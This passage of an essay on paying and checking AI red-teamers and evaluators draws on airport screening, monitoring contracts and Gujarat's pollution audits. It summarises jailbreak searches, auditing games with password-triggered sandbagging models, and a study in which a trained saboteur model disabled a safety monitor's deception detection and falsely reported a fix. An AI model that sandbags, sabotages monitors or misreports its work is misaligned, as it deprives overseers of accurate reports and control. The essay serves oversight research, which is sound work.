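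Computing time is even harder to interpret. OpenAI used more than 700,000 graphics-processor hours to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Its best attack initially got past the safeguards on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI added protections. AISI's testers were still finding other jailbreaks within hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports about 200,000 processor-hours for one part of its automated search in September, and explains that better methods now achieve more with the same computing power. Paying by the processor-hour would therefore reward inefficient searches.

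### Coverage and known weaknesses

Testers can also report which kinds of attack they tried. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and four families of automated attack. Both models almost completely resisted attacks that disguise a request in a fixed way, and most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's replies. A tester who used only fixed disguises would have found almost nothing, yet could truthfully claim to have covered thousands of requests in all ten categories.

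A buyer who pays for coverage should therefore define it by the method of attack as well as the subject. FAR.AI makes this easier by breaking jailbreaks into building blocks and combining them automatically, so it can run the same attacks on every model. But developers can train their models against any list that stays the same for long, and FAR.AI withheld some attacks. It also calls its results a floor. A model that resists the whole list has passed a fair test of known methods, but an inventive person might still find a way to break it.

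It also matters which subjects are tested, because developers protect some much better than others. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI described a model that took his team about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Averaging the two times would hide the weakness, much as Nigeria's national figures hid one in Borno.

These ten-minute jailbreaks could serve as a basic check on testers. If a red team spends a month on such a model and can't break it on any subject, it probably hasn't tried very hard. But the check is much weaker than the one for polio, because doctors find polio and other kinds of paralysis with the same search, while a tester could find an easy jailbreak on the first morning and do nothing for the rest of the month. Finding known weaknesses is strong evidence of a thorough search for a serious flaw only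 if they are about as hard to find as that flaw.

Older models could supply suitable known flaws. OpenAI keeps jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and tested GPT-6 Astra by trying them again. The old hacking jailbreaks no longer led to working attacks in its benchmark. OpenAI could also use the old jailbreaks to test a red team, with the kind of positive control that Kaur proposes. It would give the team the old model without the list of jailbreaks and count how many the team rediscovers. If the old model had five flaws as hard to find as the one in the running example, a careful tester would find four on average and a careless tester would find one.

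Such a score would have been useful for GPT-6 Astra. Four private red teams tested its safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks on software, and the company added protections against them. The private teams may have searched less thoroughly, but the results could also differ for other reasons. OpenAI's searchers could also read the model's reasoning, some of their jailbreaks may not have met the criteria set for the private teams, and the private teams may have tested a version that OpenAI had already repaired.

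A rediscovery score for each team would help separate the first explanation from the others. The team would need to be tested on old jailbreaks it had never seen, which is difficult when the same firms test one launch after another and may have found many of the jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI would soon run out of old flaws these firms hadn't seen and would have to insert some in secret.

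## Planted faults as a test of the testers

A buyer who secretly plants a flaw before a test knows there is something to find. This could help with both problems that make testers less thorough over time, because testers would have a realistic chance of earning a bonus and would come across something alarming often enough to stay alert. Most of the evidence on alertness comes from experiments in which people search a screen for rare targets.

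### Missing what is rarely there

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that many of the misses were slips by people who had noticed the target but had become used to answering quickly because they seldom saw one. When searchers could correct their last answer, they caught these mistakes.

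Slips matter little to a red team with weeks to correct them, but searchers also miss targets they never look at. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tracked searchers' eyes and found that such cases made up over half of the misses on the ordinary task. Dewis, Hout and colleagues studied 60 people and reached the conclusion in their title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026). Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

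Money helps somewhat with finding rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found them faster and more accurately when targets earned unequal rewards than when all targets earned the same. But when rarer targets earned more, how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than its reward.

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection of rare targets was a burst of displays in which targets were common and searchers learned after each answer whether they were right. It also increased false alarms.

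### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Many countries require airports to use a similar remedy called Threat Image Projection. The X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the image of a passenger's bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that the threat was fake. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. This lets the airport measure how well screeners detect threats even in a month when nobody tries to smuggle a bomb, much as health officials use other causes of paralysis to check their search for polio.

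Airports use these images mainly for training and monitoring. Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 25 of 250 ordinary displays. Some students also saw 50 displays with a planted T mixed in, which raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. As a result, they found more of the ordinary Ts, and their false alarms stayed rare.

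The benefit did not extend to kinds of target that the experimenters never planted. In the second experiment, 160 students looked for both Ts and Os. They got no better at finding Os when every planted target was a T, but improved slightly when a fifth were Os. The eye-tracking experiment helps to explain this. Planted targets raised detection from 68% to 76%, but people looked at no more items. They looked first at the items that most resembled the usual plants.

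Players of Airport Scanner, a game about finding illegal items in luggage, seem to neglect rare items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the 30 rarest, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A red team whose clients always plant jailbreaks based on role play could similarly become very good at finding those but miss an attack that uses an obscure language.

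In covert tests at American airports in 2015, baggage screeners' miss rate was as high as 95%, even though they had practised for years on X-ray images of fictional bombs. That rate doesn't measure attention alone, because an undercover tester can hide a weapon under clothing or take advantage of a hurried bag search, and practising on X-ray images doesn't prepare screeners for either.

### Ann, Bob and the till

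Planted faults can also give testers a financial reason to search. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designed a contract for a monitor whose checking takes effort and whose observations nobody else can see.

A 2010 draft of the article opens with Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to count the till every night and tell her whether it matches the bills. She is too busy to check. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting a match, Bob can make that report without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

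In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports a match. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

Suppose counting costs Bob $20 worth of effort and the wage is $100. If Ann takes money on half of the nights, Bob makes $80 a night by counting and an average of $50 by guessing. If she takes money on only 10% of nights, he can skip the counting, report a match every time and average $90. To get him to count, Ann therefore has to pay more for the rarer answer.

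Rahman uses the example of a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Effort costs each of them $1. If Robinson monitors, he sees whether Friday worked; otherwise, he can only guess. The owner usually asks Friday to work but sometimes secretly asks him to shirk. If μ is the probability that the owner asks Friday to work, Robinson earns 1/μ dollars for correctly reporting work, 1/(1 − μ) dollars for correctly reporting shirking, and nothing for a wrong report.

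| How often the owner asks Friday to shirk | Pay for correctly reporting work | Pay for correctly reporting shirking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 10% | $1.11 | $10.00 |
| 1% | $1.01 | $100.00 |

In each row, Robinson earns an average of $2 by monitoring, or $1 after the cost of his effort. If he rests and always gives the same report, he also averages $1, whichever report he chooses. He is therefore indifferent between monitoring and resting, and slightly higher payments would make monitoring the better choice. Friday's pay depends on Robinson's reports. If the owner asks Robinson to monitor a quarter of the time, Friday earns $4 when Robinson confirms that Friday worked as asked. Friday's pay then averages $1, which covers his effort.

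The reward for catching Friday grows without limit as shirking becomes rarer, just as the payment per finding does when flaws become rarer. But the owner decides how rare shirking is, and Robinson also gets paid when Friday works.

When Friday shirks, the owner loses whatever Friday would have produced. Rahman points out that Friday could instead do something that doesn't reduce output, such as changing the colour of his socks, and Robinson could report that.

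Ann's contract would have to change before a red team could use it. If a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann takes nothing, Bob loses his wage if he honestly reports the mismatch. Robinson doesn't have this problem because Friday does as the owner asks. AI models have flaws that nobody planted, so a buyer should pay a bonus when the tester's report includes the planted fault and never deduct anything for other genuine findings. Since the buyer can verify findings, it doesn't need to pay for a correct report that nothing is wrong.

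### A bonus for finding the plant

Suppose the buyer in the running example plants one fault in every model it sends out for testing. Searching carefully raises the chance of finding it from 20% to 80%, so a $50,000 bonus for finding it raises the tester's average pay by $30,000, which covers the cost of a careful search. With five planted faults, a bonus of $10,000 for each one found is enough. The table compares these bonuses with payment for real findings. A careful tester earns an average of $40,000 in every row.

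| What the buyer pays for | Payment for each | Chance that a careful tester fails to recover the $30,000 | Standard deviation of the tester's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws, present in 2% of models | $2.5 million | 98.4% | $314,000 |
| Real flaws, present in 10% of models | $500,000 | 92% | $136,000 |
| One planted fault | $50,000 | 20% | $20,000 |
| Five planted faults | $10,000 | 6% | $9,000 |

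The small firm that took on 50 contracts had a 45% chance of earning nothing when real flaws were present in 2% of models. With one planted flaw per contract, its chance of failing to recover its $1.5 million is about 1 in 3,000. The buyer and the tester also no longer need to agree on how rare real flaws are, because the bonus doesn't depend on how often they occur.

A planted fault also tests the tester much better than an empty report does. If the buyer starts 50% confident that a tester is careful, one missed plant should lower that confidence to 20%, a drop that would otherwise take 22 empty reports.

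A tester who knows there is exactly one plant can stop after finding it. If that happens on day three of a 20-day search, the buyer loses most of the work it wanted. The buyer can prevent this by varying the number of plants at random. If the number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, a tester who finds some plants learns nothing about how many are left. With an average of five plants at $10,000 each, the careful tester still averages $40,000, but fails to recover the cost of the search in about 24% of contracts, compared with 6% when there are always five plants.

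These calculations assume that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, that testers can't recognise them as plants, and that the same search covers both. If the plants are so easy that a careless tester finds 50% of them, while a careful one still finds 80%, the gap between their detection rates falls to 30 percentage points and the bonus for a single plant has to double to $100,000.

A shortcut that finds only plants would be worse, because a tester could get an excellent score without looking for real flaws. Suppose a tester can scan a model for signs of recent tampering for $5,000 and find 80% of the plants. The tester would then earn an average profit of $35,000 from the scan, compared with $10,000 from the careful search. Raising the bonus wouldn't help, because it would raise both profits equally.

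### Estimating how many flaws remain

Software engineers can also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones a program contains, a method called fault seeding. If testers find 8 of 10 planted faults, their detection rate is about 80%. If they also find four real faults, the program probably had about five (4 divided by 0.8), leaving about one unfound.

This estimate is rough. With only ten planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 44% to 97%, which implies a total of four to nine real faults, and that range doesn't account for chance in finding the four. The estimate also depends on planted faults being as easy to find as real ones. If real faults are only half as easy to find, the four that testers found suggest a total of ten.

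When testers find no real faults, the formula always gives an estimate of zero, however poor the search was. But the detection rate still gives the chance of missing any given number of flaws. A tester who finds 80% of flaws would miss a single flaw 20% of the time and two flaws only 4% of the time. An empty report from this tester is therefore good evidence, at the usual 95% level, that the model has no more than one such flaw. If the tester finds only 20% of flaws, an empty report can't rule out 13 of them.

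### Audits of models with known flaws

AI researchers have begun to test auditors by planting hidden flaws in models for them to find. In an early exercise in 2025, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that an automated auditor found seven of ten planted behaviours.

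Auditors did much worse in an exercise by AISI and FAR.AI, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). One team prepared five models, including two sandbaggers that underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to provoke false alarms. The auditors had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without retraining any models, and classified only one of the five correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each harmless model was sandbagging, and recommended one of the sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy.

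In a second round, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. They caught the sandbagger they had recommended, because a single worked example brought out its real ability. But they still got only two of the five right. They ran out of time to try the same method on the other sandbagger's hacking tasks, where it would probably have worked.

These auditors were not careless, but bonuses for correct answers would have paid them very little. A buyer who treats every missed planted fault as proof of shirking would punish testers for the limits of their methods or for a tight deadline. The buyer could set the bonus more fairly by first giving the planted faults to a team known to be careful and measuring how many it finds. If careful testers find 30% of the planted faults and careless ones find 10%, the bonus for a single fault has to be $150,000, and careful testers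 will still get no bonus 70% of the time.

Without the harmless models, an auditor who called every model a sandbagger would have had a perfect score. Tests of capability evaluators need such decoys because false claims about hidden abilities are harder to expose than fake jailbreaks. Models with passwords suit these tests well because the buyer can use the password to measure what the model can do, then see how much of that ability the evaluator elicits.

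Anthropic's auditors faced an easier task in January 2026. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, removed the monitor's ability to detect deception and reported that the problem was fixed. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models and a summary for each model. A human auditor, given two hours to review the results, classified all five models correctly.

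The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor found the other two by reading the conversations that the agent had scored as most worrying. Someone who only forwarded the summaries would have missed those two, so the measured detection gap is 67 percentage points. That is slightly larger than the 60 in the running example, although it comes from only three models.

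Sheshadri and colleagues show how much a tester's result depends on the way a flaw is planted. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in four ways and had an AI agent look for it with various tools. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. A buyer who compared two testers using flaws planted in different ways could easily mistake the better tester for the worse.

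### The costs of planting

It is hard to plant a fault that works. Kane, Jiao and colleagues screened 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026). To pass, a model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. A tester could search one of the other six models carefully and lose the bonus because the planted behaviour hardly worked.

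Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes a model that repeated itself in ordinary conversation after other researchers had planted a quirk in it, which would make any tester suspect tampering. But damage doesn't always make a planted flaw easier to find. One method of reading a model's internal workings recovered planted behaviours better from the models closest to the original. Training on pairs of better and worse answers did less damage than training on examples alone, and blending the altered model with the original also reduced the damage.

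Some shortcuts for finding planted flaws also help find real ones. Kane and colleagues retrained a small part of a model on open examples of a suspected behaviour, and models that already had the behaviour in hidden form learned it faster. This method exposed planted behaviours without the auditor knowing what triggered them. It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted, in which one of Alibaba's Qwen models tended to claim that it had run code when it hadn't. A buyer would welcome testers using such a method, whereas the scan for tampering in the earlier example is harmful because it detects only planted flaws.

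The developer has to remove every planted fault before release. If it plants five faults in each of 20 engagements and removes 99% of them, one remains for an attacker to find. Airports avoid this problem because they test screeners with pictures of bombs, which are harmless. A developer could plant faults only in a separate copy of the system, but it would then have to make sure the copy otherwise matches the released version. It could also have the planted fault release a harmless code word instead of advice on weapons. Testers would soon learn to recognise code words, though, so the safest faults to plant may also be the least convincing.

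Testers may resent secret tests. Rahman quotes an account of police investigators dropping wallets of marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. An evaluator who works without pay on principle could take a planted fault as a similar accusation. Telling testers in advance that some faults may be planted, without saying which, would make the scheme less deceptive and should still keep them searching. The exercises of 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence on resentment, because they used either AI agents or researchers who had agreed to take part in a game.

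The scheme also gives the people who run it opportunities to cheat. Rahman acknowledges that the contract breaks down if Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do. An engineer who plants a fault could likewise tip off the tester in return for a share of the $50,000. The developer, which keeps the $50,000 whenever the tester misses a planted fault, could save money by planting faults that no reasonable search would find.

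## Re-checks, rotation and who pays the tester

A buyer can also check testers without planting anything, by paying someone else to repeat part of their work. The best evidence on re-checks is an experiment on pollution auditors that economists and the state pollution regulator ran in Gujarat, India, in 2009 and 2010. It changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and what their pay depended on. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

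### Readings just below the limit

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Before the experiment, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the regulator. Plants paid about $480 for an audit, although a proper one cost around $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

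The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These rules did little to prevent false reports. When independent engineers re-measured the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, 59% of their readings were above the legal limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. An auditor who made up a reading saved the cost of measuring, and a plant reported as just under the limit was unlikely to attract attention.

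The experiment covered all 473 plants that seemed to need this kind of audit in two industrial regions. About half stayed under the old rules. The economists assigned each of the others an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.

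In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. The average was still $900, so paying for accuracy did not increase the total bill.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
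| Re-checkers' dust readings that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that falsely showed compliance | 29% | about 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with average readings 0.21 standard deviations lower. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports this as a 28% reduction. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is consistent with how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a reading was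 more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a reading was only slightly above it. The pollution estimate is less reliable than the one for false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for much of it. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Which part worked

The economists introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay may have had an effect of its own. But all those plants moved to accuracy pay at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

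Accuracy pay also can't have been the auditors' only motive. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about $520 more per plant, while the difference between the highest and lowest pay was only $350. An auditor who cared only about that year's income would still have made more money by inventing the readings. Many presumably feared losing their place in the scheme or their licence.

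The parts probably depend on one another. If auditors receive a higher fee but nobody checks them, they can take the extra money and still invent readings. If the regulator re-checks auditors but plants continue to choose them, a reputation for leniency remains valuable. And an auditor assigned at random can't afford to take measurements if the fee is too low.

In January 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors, a set fee and re-checks by academic experts, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. 3ie doesn't list pay for accuracy among the changes. The national rules that India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August also require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines.

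### Re-checking an empty report

A pollution auditor always has a measurement to report, even at a clean plant, and a re-checker can take a second one and compare them. But when two red teams in a row find nothing, the buyer learns very little about how hard the first team looked.

Suppose a second, careful tester repeats every contract in the running example, where 10% of models have a flaw. The second tester will find a missed flaw in 6.4% of contracts if the first tester was careless, and in 1.6% if the first was careful. If the buyer holds back part of the first tester's fee and keeps it whenever the second finds a missed flaw, it has to hold back $625,000 to make a $30,000 search worthwhile for the first tester. If the buyer re-checks only one contract in five, as in Gujarat, the amount rises to more than $3 million. Like pay per finding, re-checking results becomes expensive because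 there is rarely anything to find.

Capability evaluations can get round this because they can produce scores. Suppose a model solves 40% of some difficult but harmless tasks with careful elicitation and 25% with careless elicitation. If a careful second team repeats 40 of the tasks, it should see about 16 successes where the careless evaluator reported ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it repeats 160, it should see about 64 instead of 40, which would rarely happen by chance. The buyer can then catch careless elicitation even if the model has no dangerous ability, provided the evaluator can't give the harmless tasks more care than the dangerous ones.

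### Paying for a whole batch

In *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*, the economists Bohren and Kravitz (2013) worked out how to make re-checks cheaper when careless work usually looks right. They consider an auction website that hires people online to check images for obscene content. Looking at an image takes 2 cents' worth of a worker's time. Only 5% of images are obscene, so a worker who approves everything without looking is right 95% of the time.

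The website can hire a second worker to repeat the task and pay only if the two agree. Looking at the image raises a worker's chance of being paid by only five percentage points, so the wage has to be 40 cents (2 cents divided by 5%). With two workers, each image costs 80 cents.

It is much cheaper to give each worker ten images and pay only if the workers' answers agree on all ten. A worker who approves all ten without looking has a 60% chance of being right on every image. Looking at the images therefore raises the chance of payment by 40 percentage points, so a wage of about 50 cents covers 20 cents' worth of work. Two workers cost about $1 for ten images.

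| What the website can do | Cost per image |
|---|---|
| See whether workers look at the images | 2 cents |
| Impose very large fines, with few re-checks | just over 2 cents |
| Withhold wages, one image per worker | 80 cents |
| Withhold wages, ten images per worker | just under 10 cents |

A buyer of red-teaming could do the same by batching 20 contracts and paying only if a careful re-checker finds nothing that the tester missed in any of them. In the running example, the buyer would have to pay about $1.3 million for the batch, or $65,500 per contract, instead of the $625,000 needed for a single contract. The buyer would also have to pay the re-checker.

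But Bohren and Kravitz assume that workers who look never make a mistake, whereas even a careful red team misses a fifth of flaws. The team would have a 28% chance of missing a flaw that the re-checker finds. It would then lose the whole $1.3 million after spending $600,000 on honest searches. The buyer could forgive one miss per batch, but that would weaken the incentive to search.

The scheme also works only if each person expects the other to be careful. If both workers approve every image without looking, they always agree and both get paid. In the red-team version, a tester who expects the re-checker to be careless would also do better by skipping the search. The buyer could occasionally plant a fault to keep both of them from becoming careless.

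### Familiar auditors and new ones

Auditors may also become more lenient as they get to know a client. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers. It found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the supplier before and when the supplier, not the buyer, paid for the audit. Teams with less experience or training also reported fewer, as did all-male teams.

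These patterns come from audit records, not an experiment. A returning auditor might report fewer violations because the supplier has fixed some of them, not because the auditor has become more lenient. Still, the results suggest a trade-off for AI developers. Replacing evaluators regularly may prevent them from becoming too friendly with the developer, but with so few experienced people available, the replacements may be worse at finding flaws.

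One compromise is to keep the same testing organisation but rotate its staff. Toffel's 2015 summary of the research links the drop in reported violations to individual auditors returning. METR, for example, could send different staff to a developer each year and brief them on what their predecessors had learned about the developer's systems. This would suit the permanent presence that Charnock and colleagues prefer for embedded evaluators. They also list unannounced assessments as an option, which would make it harder for a developer to prepare for a re-check.

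Rotation alone is a weak safeguard. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't stop auditors from making up readings, because a plant could replace one lenient firm with another. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. That seems right for AI developers too, as long as the developer doesn't choose the evaluator.

### Pooled funds and verification organisations

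Rotating AI evaluators and paying them from a common pool are both still mostly proposals. In July 2025, Tech Policy Press published a plan for an AI Assessment Fund, to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By the plan's estimate, this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period.

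A voluntary fund would depend on developers continuing to contribute. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into a trust that it can't take back, but the board needs more money from Meta to keep going. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* and recommend that the law make developers pay.

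Independent verification organisations are licensed bodies that would assess whether AI systems meet safety requirements. In Kalkar and colleagues' design, a separate administrator would choose one from those with the right expertise and pay it for completing agreed stages of the work. Another body would review a sample of assessments and could order more testing at the verification organisation's expense. This design is fairly close to Gujarat's, which combined outside assignment, central payment and re-checks.

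American legislators have started to create parts of such a system, according to Kalkar and colleagues:

| Measure | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | A pilot with up to five verification organisations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Became law in July 2026 | Yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | Official status for verification organisations, which no developer has to use |
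| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Assessments of the largest developers every six months by licensed organisations |

No organization yet has the job of administering the proposed pooled fund or certifying evaluators. In Illinois, the auditor must be financially independent, but Charnock and colleagues quote a clause that requires developers to "retain a third party" for the audit. If that lets developers choose their auditor, it keeps the feature of Gujarat's old system that most encouraged auditors to be lenient.

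*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" with the power to take away an AI auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. Fear of losing work probably kept many of Gujarat's auditors honest, so this power could matter more than a modest accuracy bonus. But the body would still need a way to recognise careless work.

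A simulation could help explore whether evaluators become captured by their clients and whether pooled payment would prevent it. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six developers, an evaluator, funders, a regulator and 51 groups of customers. They acknowledge that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when developers pay them, but their case study varies the secrecy of the evaluator's tests, not who pays for them. Keeping the tests secret brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests and further from it on a few. This result isn't evidence about capture, and they describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions.

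### What a ban on contingent pay should forbid

The AI Evaluator Forum's rule against rewards that depend on findings covers pay for a favourable verdict, pay for the number of findings, and pay for accuracy, though the three have very different effects.

Rules should certainly forbid paying testers more for a favourable verdict, which is worse than paying a flat fee. But such a ban would have achieved little under Gujarat's old rules, because plants that wanted a better verdict could hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

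Paying testers by the number of findings is harder to judge. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, pays some auditors a share of the improper payments they recover from hospitals and other providers. The economist Maggie Shi found that each dollar spent on this kind of monitoring saved the government $24 to $29. Most of the savings came from hospitals changing their behaviour afterwards, not from the recovered payments. This is good evidence that auditors paid by results can deter waste, but it doesn't show that they would keep searching if there were hardly anything to find, because Medicare's auditors had plenty of questionable hospital bills to find.

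For AI, it makes sense to allow payment per finding for jailbreaks, which the buyer can easily verify, but to ban it for judgements about dangerous capabilities, which are easier to exaggerate. Kalkar and colleagues would bar verification organisations from earning more for favourable results or for finding more failures.

Pay for accuracy should be allowed. Read literally, the forum's rule would forbid the payments in Gujarat's second year, because they depended on the readings that auditors reported. It would also forbid a bonus for finding a planted fault. Neither payment gives a tester a reason to prefer good news to bad. Kalkar and colleagues' narrower wording seems to allow accuracy pay, and they would let the oversight body penalise poor work.

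The main danger of tying pay to accuracy is that a developer could punish testers for unwelcome findings by calling those findings inaccurate. Someone other than the developer should therefore run the re-checks or plant the faults, under terms that everyone agrees on before the test begins.

### When a re-check is hard to trust

Gujarat had engineering colleges that could re-check the auditors and never competed with them for the same work. AI has no comparable group of outside checkers. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators with close social and professional ties to developers' staff. A re-checker is likely to be either a competitor of the original tester, who could gain from finding fault, or a former colleague, who has a reason to overlook it. Every re-check also takes expert time that could have gone into testing another model.

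Secrecy makes re-checks harder still. A pollution re-checker needs access to a chimney and a drain, while a red team may need unreleased models and details of the safeguards, which each additional team could leak. The buyer must also decide whether to give the re-checker the original tester's logs. With the logs, a re-checker can verify that the attacks took place, but it can also copy the conclusions without doing any work. Its result will be more independent if it doesn't see the logs, but then it can't say whether the original tester ran the attacks.

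The model may change between the test and the re-check. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and the typical gap in Gujarat was ten days. If the developer fixes a jailbreak during that time, an honest finding will fail the re-check. If an update creates a new flaw, a tester who honestly reported finding nothing will look careless. The developer can avoid both problems by keeping a frozen copy of the model and all its filters and letting the re-checker use it. The re-checker may not get that access, though. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they couldn't query the model involved.

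Two careful testers may also miss the same flaws. In the running example, the chance of a flaw is 2.2% after one careful search finds nothing. A second careful search that finds nothing lowers it to 0.4% if the testers' mistakes are unrelated, but leaves it at 2.2% if both use the same methods and miss exactly the same flaws. In that case, the buyer has spent another $30,000 and learned nothing more about the model. A re-checker with different methods is more likely to find what the original tester missed. But the re-check is then a less fair test of whether the original tester was careful, because that tester may have searched thoroughly with methods that could never have found the flaw.
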